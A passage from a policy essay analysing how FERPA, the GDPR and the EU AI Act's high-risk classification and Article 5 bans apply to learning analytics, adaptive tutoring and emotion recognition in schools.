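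American law comes close to this idea. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), schools generally need a parent's consent to release a pupil's records, with exceptions such as emergencies. A deputy who works in a school can count as a "school official" and see records that the job there requires, but can't pass them to the rest of the sheriff's office without consent or another exception. Student Privacy Compass concluded that Pasco's practices broke these rules, pointing to the office's statement that it could check attendance records to see whether a student was absent when a crime occurred. The US Department of Education opened an investigation in April 2021, according to EPIC's *Department of Education Investigating School District's Disclosure of Personal Data* (2021). Families couldn't enforce the law themselves because FERPA gives them no right to sue, according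 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*.

The skill estimate fits the norms of a classroom, where teachers have long judged what pupils can do and chosen work to match. For the risk score, the kind of information matters most. Students expect an adviser to know their grades, but not when they entered their dormitory or what they bought in the canteen. Rubel and Jones similarly ask universities to specify from whom a student has privacy. For example, a student's essay mark may not be private from her lecturer but may be largely private from the company that hosts the essay.

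Two studies suggest that students think in similar terms. Yi-Shan Tsai and colleagues, in *The privacy paradox and its implications for learning analytics* (2020), surveyed 674 students at a British university and held focus groups with 26. The students judged the use of their data mainly by its purpose, who had access and whether it was anonymous. Kyle Jones and colleagues interviewed 112 undergraduates at eight American institutions for *"We're Being Tracked at All Times"* (2020). Most knew little about learning analytics, and many saw potential in it, but they had definite views about when and with whom a university should share data, and wanted the university to ask for their consent.

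Trust also varies by country. In a 2024 survey of 762 university students, Olga Viberg and colleagues found that students generally trusted their institutions with their data but felt they had limited control over it. German and Swedish students were the most trusting, while American students saw more risk. Surveys like these can't determine what universities may do, because students can't object to practices they don't know about.

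Nissenbaum's theory is partly conservative because it starts from existing norms. Pasco's sheriff could have argued that sharing school data was the norm there, since it went back 20 years. Nissenbaum anticipates this objection by also asking whether a flow of information serves the values and purposes of its setting. Pasco's data sharing fails this test because children who know that a bad grade may interest the police have reason to hide their problems from teachers. But the test relies on agreement about what schools are for, so it doesn't settle disputes about their purpose.

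### Where the tests agree and where they part

| Test | Skill estimate picks an exercise | Risk score goes to an adviser | School records go to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Passes | Passes as a school purpose | Fails, unless "safety" counts as a school purpose |
| Consent | Doubtful if the homework is compulsory | Passes if refusing costs nothing | Fails |
| Benefit | Passes, with a modest gain | Passes only if effective help follows | Fails for lack of evidence |
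| Visibility | Passes if the student can see and test it | Passes only in part, since she can't disprove a forecast | Fails |
| Context | Passes | Depends on which data go into it | Fails |

The tests give nearly the same results for the skill estimate and the police records, and the exceptions come from weaknesses in the tests. The consent test gives an uncertain result for the skill estimate because students can't easily refuse schoolwork, although the estimate does them little harm. Officials can stretch the purpose test to allow the police records because they can describe almost anything in a school as a safety matter.

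The main disagreement is about the risk score. A university could pass the purpose test just by saying that it wants fewer students to drop out. To pass the others, it would have to leave out data that students wouldn't expect an adviser to see, show them the facts behind their scores, let them refuse, and pay for enough advisers. A university could meet all these conditions at once, but few of the laws above would require it to.

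### The critics of the premise

Some critics doubt that anyone can separate benign modelling from harmful modelling. Neil Selwyn, a sociologist of education, argues in *What's the Problem with Learning Analytics?* (2019) that these systems entrench existing inequalities, disempower vulnerable groups and draw public education further into a profit-led data economy. On this view, the harm begins before anyone misuses a score, because a system that represents a student by her clicks and marks leaves out most of her life and directs attention to her problems instead of her school's. Perdomo and colleagues' finding that the school accounted for most of the difference in Wisconsin's graduation rates gives this argument some support.

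The Pasco case supports a related worry about reuse. The school district had already built an early-warning system for other reasons, so the sheriff's office didn't need to build its own surveillance system for schools. The safeguard was an agreement between the two public bodies. When the reporters asked the superintendent about the list, he said the agreement limited the sheriff to "official law enforcement purposes" and he assumed the sheriff was keeping to it.

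Selwyn suggests reforming school analytics rather than abandoning it, with more open designs that give students real control and better reflect their lives, and changes to the industry that sells analytics. His objections are hard to answer for forecasts built on family background, but much weaker against an estimate of whether a pupil can add fractions.

The risk of reuse also depends on what a school stores. A school that keeps only a tutor's current estimates of students' skills, and deletes them at the end of the year, has little data that the police could request. It can't do this with an early-warning system, which needs years of earlier students' records.

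## When educational software becomes high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also classifies systems mainly by purpose, but it uses a closed list instead of a broad phrase like California's "school purposes". Annex III names four educational uses, and a system intended for any of them is normally high-risk. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system outside the list, however much it records about a student. The maker of a mathematics program therefore needs to know whether choosing exercises, informing a teacher or recommending a class counts as a listed use.

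### Admission, evaluation and level

Point 3(a) of Annex III covers systems that determine access or admission to educational institutions, or assign people to them. A program that scores university applications is a clear example. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems extend the point to software that assigns students to courses within an institution or decides who is eligible for a scholarship. A website that suggests degree courses to a school-leaver based on her interests is not covered, because she still has to apply and the university still decides whether to admit her.

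Point 3(b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". This includes exam-marking software. Read literally, the point also covers the mathematics program, which evaluates what a student can do with fractions and uses the result to choose her next exercise.

Point 3(c) covers systems that assess the level of education a person will receive or be able to access. The Commission has in mind students moving on within a course of study, for example into the next year or a higher-level class, and students taking a placement test before starting one. Point 3(d) covers systems that detect cheating in tests.

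All four points apply only in the context of educational and vocational training institutions. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include private schools, early childhood education, universities, adult education and online teaching. Software for training teachers is outside point 3, though the Act's employment rules may cover it. According to the Act's preamble, the listed uses can shape a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living. That is a good reason to regulate admissions software, but it is hard to apply to software choosing between two fraction problems for a student.

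### The draft guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples. The Commission consulted in June and July 2025, held workshops in December, and missed its February 2026 deadline, as Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It published a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version of the guidelines by early December 2026, so the effect of the comments is not yet known. At least one date in the May draft needs correcting, because the draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already on the market, and the amended Act has moved it to 2 December 2027. BSA, the software industry's trade association, asked for the later date in its response to the *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026).

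The draft's treatment of point 3(b) depends on teachers' distinction between formative assessment, which is meant to help a student improve, and summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification. According to the European Commission, point 3(b) covers only systems whose evaluation contributes to a summative result that affects a student's education or career. Software is high-risk if it sets a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts later. Programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises, tutors that give feedback, and analytics platforms that show teachers how students are progressing are not high-risk.

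Tools that students choose for themselves are also outside the high-risk class, unless they lead to a credential that public authorities recognise. A language app that corrects someone's Spanish has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, but it would probably have all of them if it awarded an officially recognised certificate based on its own test.

Some of the Commission's examples are borderline. A companion for students with dyslexia, autism or ADHD can read text aloud, change the font and pace, and inform the teacher's lessons without becoming high-risk, because nobody uses it for grading. (The Commission says it also caters for "learning styles", but the evidence for these is poor.) A learning assistant that reports on a student's strengths and weaknesses after each unit is high-risk if the teacher uses those reports when setting grades.

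Under this approach, whether educational software is high-risk depends on how its output is used, not on its technology or the amount of data it holds. A program that marks one essay and keeps no record of the student is high-risk if the mark counts towards the year's result, whereas a program that has stored three years of a student's clicks is not high-risk if it only chooses her exercises.

Dropout prediction shows a weakness in this classification. None of the Commission's education examples is a system that predicts dropout, and the closest, an analytics platform that gives teachers insights, is not high-risk. Point 3(b) would be a poor fit anyway, because predicting that a student will drop out doesn't evaluate what she has learned. A score like Wisconsin's, which used race and family income, could therefore avoid the high-risk rules if counsellors used it only to choose whom to help.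 It would be high-risk if a school used it to decide which courses a student could take. The GDPR covers both uses, but in the first case the AI Act would impose more duties on a program that marks essays than on the dropout score.

### Whether a teacher's approval makes a difference

The European Commission holds that human involvement can't take a system off the high-risk list, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them. The Commission accepts that teachers may reject a placement recommendation, but still treats placement software as high-risk because a badly designed system could put students at the wrong level and damage their long-term prospects.

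Professional testing bodies would prefer a less strict rule. The e-Assessment Association, in *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, distinguishes systems that directly determine results from those that make recommendations to people and those that support the process without evaluating anyone. It points out that regulated exams already have trained examiners, moderation, statistical checks and appeals. These safeguards make a reasonable case for lighter duties on exam boards. But a teacher with 120 reports to write in a week has no moderator and may simply accept the grades a program suggests.

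CDT Europe, the European arm of the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, makes the opposite complaint. It told the Commission that several examples in the draft wrongly suggest human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk class, according to the CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. It wants more emphasis on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The group may have some influence on the final text, since its deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, became co-chair of the AI Act Advisory Forum in November, as Uuk reports.

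### The filter

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk class through Article 6(3), known as the filter. It exists because some software does a minor job close to an important decision without affecting the result. The provider assesses its own system, which has to meet one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates each of them from education:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for. Ranking the applications would go too far.
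- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished. It may check a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording if it leaves the difficulty and content alone.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. For example, it may flag a teacher who suddenly gives low grades for work that used to earn high ones.
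- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating or indexing the documents in an application. A specific recommendation about the applicant is not preparatory.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because the Act requires that the system not materially influence the outcome. CDT Europe wants the Commission to state more firmly that a system that does materially influence it stays high-risk even if it appears to meet a condition.

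A provider that uses the filter must document its assessment before selling the system and register it in an EU database, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The law firm adds that customers won't buy a system if they disagree with its provider's classification. A provider whose product isn't on the list has neither duty, so a school may never see why the company thinks its tutoring software is exempt.

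A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption from high-risk classification. A learner model almost certainly profiles the student, but that alone doesn't make a tutor high-risk, because losing the exemption doesn't add a use to the list in Annex III. A film service also profiles its users when it estimates their tastes, and it isn't high-risk, because recommending films is not a listed use. A provider should therefore first check whether its system's intended purpose is listed. Profiling affects the classification only if it is, in which case the system is high-risk even if it meets all four conditions for the exemption.

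The filter can therefore never exempt products built on a learner model. It mostly helps programs that organise documents or check teachers' work, and even there the European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission says that software assigning children to schools by home address, catchment area, available places and siblings' schools is profiling, although it says elsewhere that sorting people by known facts need not be. Yet it allows the exemption for a tool that reads a student's education and work history and suggests questions for testing their readiness for a course. That tool seems to depend more on judging the student than the school-assignment software does.

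Software that compares a teacher's grades with her earlier grading can use the filter, while software that checks recruiters for unusual decisions can't, because it also evaluates their personal characteristics. But comparing a teacher with her own past grading comes close to evaluating her as well. Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025) gave the Commission some warning of such problems in *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, where they concentrated on the education uses and looked for undefined terms and conflicts between the Act and the GDPR.

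### One mathematics platform, five configurations

Suppose a company's mathematics platform uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate a student's skills. The company can sell it in five configurations, which all hold the same estimates and differ mainly in what happens to them.

| Configuration | Listed use | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | None | No |
| Teacher dashboard | None | No |
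| End-of-unit report used for grades | 3(b) | Yes |
| Course placement | 3(c), and probably 3(a) | Yes |
| Special-needs classification | 3(c) | Yes |

In the practice version, the estimate only picks the student's next problem, and nobody else sees it. The Commission explicitly excludes this kind of adaptive software from the high-risk category, so the filter is irrelevant. The school still has its GDPR duties because the program profiles the student.

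The dashboard shows her teacher that 11 of 28 students have estimates below 0.50 for adding fractions with different denominators, so the teacher covers the topic again. The Commission would treat this as learning analytics. But the dashboard could become high-risk more easily than the practice version, because a small change could turn it into a marking tool. If the company added a button that converted the estimates into letter grades and copied them into the school's gradebook, it could hardly claim that it didn't intend them for grading.

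The end-of-unit report lists each student's strengths and weaknesses and proposes a grade, which the teacher takes into account at the end of term. It closely resembles the Commission's learning assistant, so it falls under point 3(b) even though it also helps students improve. The company could not escape this classification by arguing that the report only prepares the teacher's decision, because evaluating a particular student is more than preparation and because the learner model profiles her.

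The platform's course placement feature tests new students in September and recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for each. Point 3(c) covers this, and the Commission reads point 3(a) as also covering the assignment of students to courses within a school. Placement tests often use fairly simple models. Item response theory, for example, relies on a logistic formula in its simplest form. CDT Europe opposes suggestions that systems built on linear or logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, should be outside Annex III. Excluding them could exempt a placement test from the high-risk duties even though it still determined which class a student joined.

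In the special-needs configuration, the platform combines its estimates with IQ tests, behavioural assessments, psychologists' reports and medical history, then recommends an educational programme and a level of support. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example under point 3(c). A mistake here could do more harm than in any other configuration, and the GDPR's limits on health data also apply. If the school only told the platform that a student had dyslexia so that it would show her larger type, the platform would not be high-risk.

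The company might sell the configurations as separate modules and treat only some as high-risk. The Commission allows this for separable parts, but it treats parts that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system. If the placement module used estimates from a year of practice, the company would probably have to make the practice module meet the high-risk standard too. It could avoid that by having the placement module run its own test and use no practice records. The rule therefore gives companies a commercial reason to keep practice records out of placement decisions.

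### Whether the exclusion fits the words of point 3(b)

The Commission's exclusion of practice software is hard to reconcile with the phrase about steering, because an adaptive tutor evaluates what a student has learned and uses the result to steer her learning several times an hour. The word "including" suggests that the legislators wanted to make sure the Act covered such uses.

The draft doesn't deal with this difficulty directly. The European Commission's list of the four educational uses shortens point 3(b) to evaluating people's learning outcomes and leaves out the steering phrase. Later, the Commission gives examples of possible purposes for such an evaluation, including "identifying gaps in mastery" and automatically personalising what a student studies next. This describes the mathematics program quite well. Two paragraphs further on, the Commission limits the point to summative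 assessment, and its textual argument is that this follows from the words "evaluate learning outcomes".

That argument has some support in EU education policy, where "learning outcomes" usually means what a learner knows and can do on completing a period of learning. This is closer to what an end-of-year exam measures than to the answer to one fraction problem. The steering phrase still has a meaning on this reading, since a school can use an exam result to place a student in a remedial course. But point 3(c) already covers most decisions of that kind, so the phrase would add very little.

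The exclusion also fits the purpose of the list, because a poorly chosen exercise rarely affects anyone's career. Without the exclusion, nearly every adaptive exercise program in a European school would be high-risk, since they all profile students and the filter therefore couldn't exempt them. The legislators left no middle category for systems that profile people but do little harm, which may explain why the Commission kept such systems off the list.

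CDT Europe argues that formative assessment should be treated as high-risk, like summative assessment, because it can significantly influence students' results. The argument is most persuasive for a program that controls a student's whole route through a subject, since that program can limit which exam she is ready for without giving her a grade. The argument is much less persuasive for a hint or a correction, which she can ignore.

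A better line might separate software that controls which topics a student reaches from software that helps her with the topic she is on. The European Commission comes close to this in its discussion of point 3(c), which it applies to systems that determine the most suitable "course, programme, or training module" for a student to follow next. A module may last only a week or two, and adaptive platforms move students from one module to the next. The Commission's discussion could therefore exclude a platform under point 3(b) but include it under point 3(c). The final guidelines will need to explain how large a unit of study has to be before choosing it counts as assessing a student's level.

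The draft also makes two statements about profiling that appear contradictory but are compatible. The Commission writes that educational systems on the list will often profile students and "should always be classified as high-risk", even if they meet a condition of the filter. A few paragraphs later, it says that intelligent tutoring systems, which also profile students, should not be classified as high-risk. The first statement covers only systems that already have a listed use, and the Commission thinks tutoring systems don't have one.

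The earlier statement is still loosely worded because, taken literally, it would make every listed educational system high-risk, including those that don't profile anyone. The Commission can't mean that, since it exempts several of them, including a calculator that averages a student's marks for the year. The statement would be clearer if it referred only to listed systems that profile students.

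The Court of Justice normally considers a law's wording, context and purpose together. The Commission's reading of point 3(b) fits the purpose better than the literal reading does, but it fits the wording less well. A company that relies on the draft is therefore taking a risk, though probably a small one in the short term.

### When a teacher starts using a practice tool for grades

Even if the company sells only the practice version and excludes grading in all its documents, a mathematics department might count the estimates as a fifth of the term grade. The company's product stays outside the high-risk class, but the school has repurposed it and so takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

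A school that turns an AI system into a high-risk one takes on a provider's duties, so it would need technical documentation and a risk management process for a model it didn't build. Article 25 normally obliges the original provider to help with information and technical access. That obligation doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful company will specify this, which leaves the school without the documents it needs to carry out its duties.

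A single teacher who copies the estimates into her gradebook is a harder case. It isn't clear that one person's habit changes a system's intended purpose, and the school, which is the deployer, may not know about it. The Commission treats the learning assistant in its example as high-risk because the teacher uses the reports for grades, but it doesn't say whether the provider planned for that, so the example doesn't settle the question. Elsewhere in the draft, only the provider's intention counts.

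The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and has received some conflicting advice in the consultation. CDT Europe asked it to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes responsible as a provider. BSA wants responsibility to pass to any customer that chooses a high-risk use for a general-purpose system, because the provider may be unable to see or control what its customers do. That argument is weaker for school software, because a company that hosts the dashboard could notice if a school downloaded every student's estimates in the last week of term and ask why.

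Until those guidelines appear, a school can avoid most of the difficulty by telling its teachers in writing that the estimates don't count towards grades. It can also ask the company to show the estimates as topics to practise instead of percentages, which are easy to mistake for marks.

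## What the AI Act bans in education

A tutoring program that isn't on the high-risk list can still have illegal features. Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, including, under Article 5(1)(f), AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. If the mathematics company added a webcam that scored how bored each student looked, European schools couldn't use it, however much documentation or human oversight it had.

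*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) gives the fullest account of these bans. The European Commission published it two days after the bans began to apply. It is separate from the draft on high-risk systems and, like that draft, doesn't bind the courts.

### What the ban on inferring emotions covers

The ban applies to both providers and deployers. The mathematics company would break it by selling the webcam feature to schools, even if no school switched it on.

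The Act's preamble gives happiness, sadness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction as examples of emotions. The European Commission interprets the term broadly and adds that a company can't avoid the ban by calling anger an angry attitude. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions. A system may also detect that a student is smiling, but the ban applies once it infers from the smile that she is happy.

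The system must also use biometric data, which under the Act come from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits. The European Commission counts data on faces, voices, gestures, eye movements, heartbeats and typing rhythm as biometric, but not the content of a written text. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the condition from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. It also holds that bans with the highest fines should have a narrow scope, though it reads "emotions" and "education institutions" broadly. The condition currently keeps a large class of systems outside the ban, but a court could decide that the legislators left it out of Article 5(1)(f) on purpose.

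The ban on emotion recognition covers public and private education institutions at every level, online or in person, and extends to admission tests. A school breaks the ban if it requires students to use a language app that infers emotions from their faces, but the ban doesn't apply to a student who uses the same app on her own to practise Spanish at home. Outside education and workplaces, emotion recognition is normally a high-risk use, and deployers must tell people that they are exposed to it.

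The European Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device. A student with autism could use emotion recognition to understand classmates, but a school couldn't use it to look for depression or monitor general well-being. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The Commission lets employers check the concentration of someone handling dangerous chemicals, and a vocational school could probably do the same for a student, but it couldn't use the results in the student's marks.

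### Weak science and unequal power

Recital 44, part of the Act's preamble, bases the ban on doubts about whether these systems work and on the unequal power between institutions and the people in them. It cites the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Scowling, for example, would be a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowled, a specific sign if people rarely scowled for other reasons, and a generalisable sign if both held across cultures and situations.

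In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, which the Commission cites, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for a face to reveal what someone feels. Barrett said in an interview that year that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when angry.

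A low rate like that causes many false alarms. Suppose a student is angry for 50 of 1,000 moments in class and scowls in 30 percent of them, or 15 moments. Suppose she also scowls in 10 percent of the other 950, or 95 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. A camera that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be right in 15 of 110 reports, or about 14 percent.

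Later studies haven't settled the question. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies in 2021 and found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed the expected expression. That year, Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports events. This is evidence against the view that expressions vary arbitrarily between cultures. But the study linked expressions to situations, not to what any one person felt, which a tutor would need to know. Newer systems that combine a face with the student's words and current task may do better.

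The power imbalance explains why the ban covers only schools and workplaces. Weak science alone doesn't explain this limit, because the Act doesn't stop shops from analysing their customers' faces. A customer can leave the shop, while a student who turns off her webcam may be marked absent. The power imbalance would still be a reason for the ban if the technology improved, since an accurate record of a student's boredom might be more intrusive than an inaccurate one.

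The ban has no exception for consent, whereas the Act's new ban on AI-generated intimate images has one for explicit consent, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The difference makes sense because a student can't easily refuse her school.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises the Act for doubting emotion recognition in its preamble and then using it as a legal category, and favours the term "biometric pattern classification". That term is more accurate, but a head teacher would more easily recognise "emotion recognition" in a brochure. The Act also defines these systems by their purpose, so the definition covers systems that don't work.

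### Near-identical systems

Small differences in design can decide whether a school may use a system.

| Banned in a school | Outside the ban on inferring emotions |
|---|---|
| A webcam scores how bored a student looks | A tutor infers from her typed messages that she is frustrated |
| A program infers stress from her typing rhythm | A program infers stress from the words she types |
| An eye-tracker estimates her interest in a text | An eye-tracker records which line she is reading |
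| A camera concludes that she is sad | A camera detects that she is falling asleep |

The text-based systems fall outside the ban because of the kind of data they use, although their conclusions may be no more reliable. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personalities from old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own reports. The study measured personality, not emotion, and the models are old, but the result gives no reason to trust inferences from text much more than inferences from faces.

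*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) describes a system that predicts a speaker's next emotion. It points out that the Act doesn't categorically cover inference from text alone, which is what most of its experiments test, but still recommends telling people about the monitoring and having a person review high-stakes predictions. The GDPR would require a school to inform students anyway, and would treat a guess that a student is depressed as health data.

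The typing example is harder to apply to real tutoring software, which often records timing without analysing how anyone types. The gaps between keystrokes reflect how a person's fingers move, and the European Commission counts them as biometric. The time a student takes to answer probably isn't biometric, because it depends on the question as much as on her. A program that infers frustration from long pauses and repeated requests for hints is therefore probably legal, but no authority has drawn an exact line between answer times and keystroke analysis. Similarly, a school can't use a tutor that judges a student's mood from her tone of voice, but it could probably use one that converts her speech to text and judges only the words.

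An eye-tracker that follows a student's gaze infers no emotion, whether it scrolls the page for her or, in some exam software, looks for signs of hidden notes. But the European Commission says that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. Including attention is more surprising, since a student can concentrate without feeling much. EPALE's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, a summary on the EU's adult learning platform, adds motivation. A reading tutor may therefore record that a child stopped on line four, but may not conclude from her eyes that she lost interest.

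The exclusion of tiredness comes from systems that warn pilots and drivers. In a classroom, half-closed eyes may mean that a student slept badly or is bored, and a company might report tiredness when its software was built to detect boredom. The Commission doesn't accept "attitude" as a way around the ban, so it is unlikely to accept "tiredness" used this way. But to prove that the software was built to detect boredom, an authority would have to examine how the company trained it.

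### Where the guidelines leave doubt

A post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* series identifies several gaps, the largest concerning intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The post concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban, whereas the Dutch data protection authority includes them. One sentence in the guidelines supports the Dutch reading, but the Commission never explains what an intention is. A system that watched students' faces in online lessons to predict who intended to drop out would be banned under the Dutch reading and high-risk under the other. Neither reading affects a forecast based on grades and absences, like Wisconsin's, because it isn't biometric.

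The Future of Privacy Forum also asks whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function. The European Commission has mostly answered this for schools that use the function. It says exam software that can legally track gaze would be banned if it also detected anxiety. The Commission is less clear about schools that leave the function switched off. It suggests in a footnote that a provider may break the ban by selling technology capable of inferring emotions, which, taken literally, could cover any video software that can describe a face.

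Nor does the Act distinguish emotions from moods, which last longer. The Commission's broad reading of "emotions" probably includes both.

The scope of the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in education also depends on what counts as biometric data. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Commission doesn't apply that requirement to the AI Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court applied the requirement, a webcam that scored students' boredom without being able to identify them could become legal. That would defeat much of the ban's purpose, so the Commission's reading seems better.

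The European Commission also allows emotion recognition in role-play, such as training for actors or teachers, provided that the results can't affect their marks. This is sensible, since an actor may want to know whether she looks angry. But Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission doesn't explain the legal basis for this one. If a harmless learning purpose is enough for acting students, a company could ask why it isn't enough for an AI mathematics tutor that never reports to the teacher.

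### Tutors that respond to emotion

Researchers have long tried to build software that notices, as a human tutor does, when a student is about to give up. They call this affect-aware tutoring. In 2010, Sidney D'Mello and colleagues reported a test of AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. One version tracked students' faces and posture as well as their dialogue, and responded to boredom, confusion or frustration with encouragement. Among 84 students, it improved learning for those who started with little knowledge of the subject, who may need help most. Under the AI Act, a European school could not use that version today.

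The ban therefore has a drawback, but probably a small one. One modest experiment doesn't show that the cameras made the difference, and none of the larger trials of tutoring systems tested adaptation to emotion. A tutoring system can also respond to most of what matters without cameras. After three wrong answers it can offer a worked example, and it can ask the student whether the problem is too hard. Anthony Botelho, Ryan Baker and Neil Heffernan reported in 2017 that a neural network could detect students' emotional states from ASSISTments logs alone, more accurately than earlier detectors of this kind. A school could probably use such a detector under Article 5, though the GDPR would still apply.

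Cameras may also change the behaviour they measure. A student who knows that software is scoring her face has a reason to look interested, which takes effort away from the mathematics. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the evidence on affect-aware tutoring can still improve, but better evidence would not remove the concern about power.

The objection is stronger for students who can't type or speak easily, because a facial expression or movement may be the clearest sign of distress for some of them. The medical exception could help, but a company would have to certify its tutor as a medical device, and few makers of school software are likely to do so.

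Where emotional inference is legal, students still need a way to contest it. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that existing rules govern whether and where emotion AI may operate, but not who decides what a measured emotion means. It proposes letting people correct or reject the system's reading. A text-based tutor could easily do this by telling a student that she seems frustrated and accepting her answer that she is only thinking. This kind of open learner model suits feelings better than skills, because a student usually knows more about her feelings than the program does.

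### The other bans applied to learners

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It applies even if nobody intends the harm. If the mathematics program showed parents falsely low scores to sell them tuition, and they went into debt to pay for it, the practice would probably meet every condition. Advertising tuition in a week when the student's scores really had fallen would be well timed but not deceptive. The European Commission doesn't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, though the GDPR may still forbid an advertisement timed this way.

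Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must again show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may be less able to make one. The European Commission gives the example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, at the expense of sleep, concentration and school results. The ban would cover a fractions game built this way even if it taught fractions well. It would not cover one that awarded a badge after ten problems and suggested a break, because encouraging children to practise isn't in itself exploitation. The Commission says the ban doesn't affect uses such as support for children's learning and personalised learning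 for people with disabilities.

Article 5(1)(c) bans some forms of social scoring, which means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that takes place in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The European Commission gives the example of an authority that looks for fraud in student housing grants using applicants' internet connections, family status and level of education. An authority that checked their declared income and rent against official records would be using relevant data for a legitimate purpose, so the ban wouldn't apply.

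A dropout score like Wisconsin's also evaluates students over time by personal characteristics, but it probably isn't banned if counsellors use it to offer help. The Commission warns, however, that preferential treatment for some people can mean worse treatment for others. A school would therefore have to justify giving scarce tutoring to students with high risk scores, which it usually could. Using the same score to refuse a student a place on a school trip would be much harder to justify. The ban may also apply to a score for a whole school if it is built from students' behaviour and directly affects those students.

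Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The European Commission describes a police tool that rates children partly by the ratings of their siblings and friends, and considers it likely to be illegal. A list like Pasco County's could also be banned if an AI system produced it. But if the police had messages in which a 17-year-old arranged to sell stolen phones, an officer could use AI to help assess his involvement, because the assessment would already rest on verifiable facts about a crime. The Act would classify that system as high-risk. The ban doesn't cover a school's prediction that a student will skip lessons, as long as truancy isn't a criminal offence for the student.

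Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation, which means sorting individuals by their biometric data, when the aim is to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or other beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. An AI speech tutor that claimed to deduce a pupil's race from her voice would be banned. A camera that recorded which pupils wore headscarves would not, because the European Commission doesn't count clothing as biometric data, even though the school could infer their religion from the recordings. The GDPR's limits on religious data would still apply. Disability isn't on the list, so software that inferred dyslexia from a child's eye movements would probably be high-risk but not banned.

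### What the bans select

None of these bans applies to profiling in itself. Only the crime ban mentions profiling, and it applies only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality. The ban on inferring emotions depends on the setting and on whether the evidence is biometric. The ban on categorisation depends on whether biometric evidence is used to reach a sensitive conclusion. The bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on harm, and the ban on social scoring depends on how people are treated because of their scores. A learner model that stores three years of a student's answers has none of these features unless someone adds one.

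This precision keeps ordinary tutoring outside the ban on inferring emotions, but it also makes the ban fairly easy to avoid. Horiuchi describes an employer who receives a score labelling an applicant emotionally unstable. The score could come from a device that records brain signals or from the applicant's writing and online posts. The employer makes the same decision either way, but the law may treat the two cases differently. A university that wanted to know which applicants were anxious could likewise avoid the ban by replacing a webcam interview with software that analysed their essays, though software that helped to decide admission would be high-risk.

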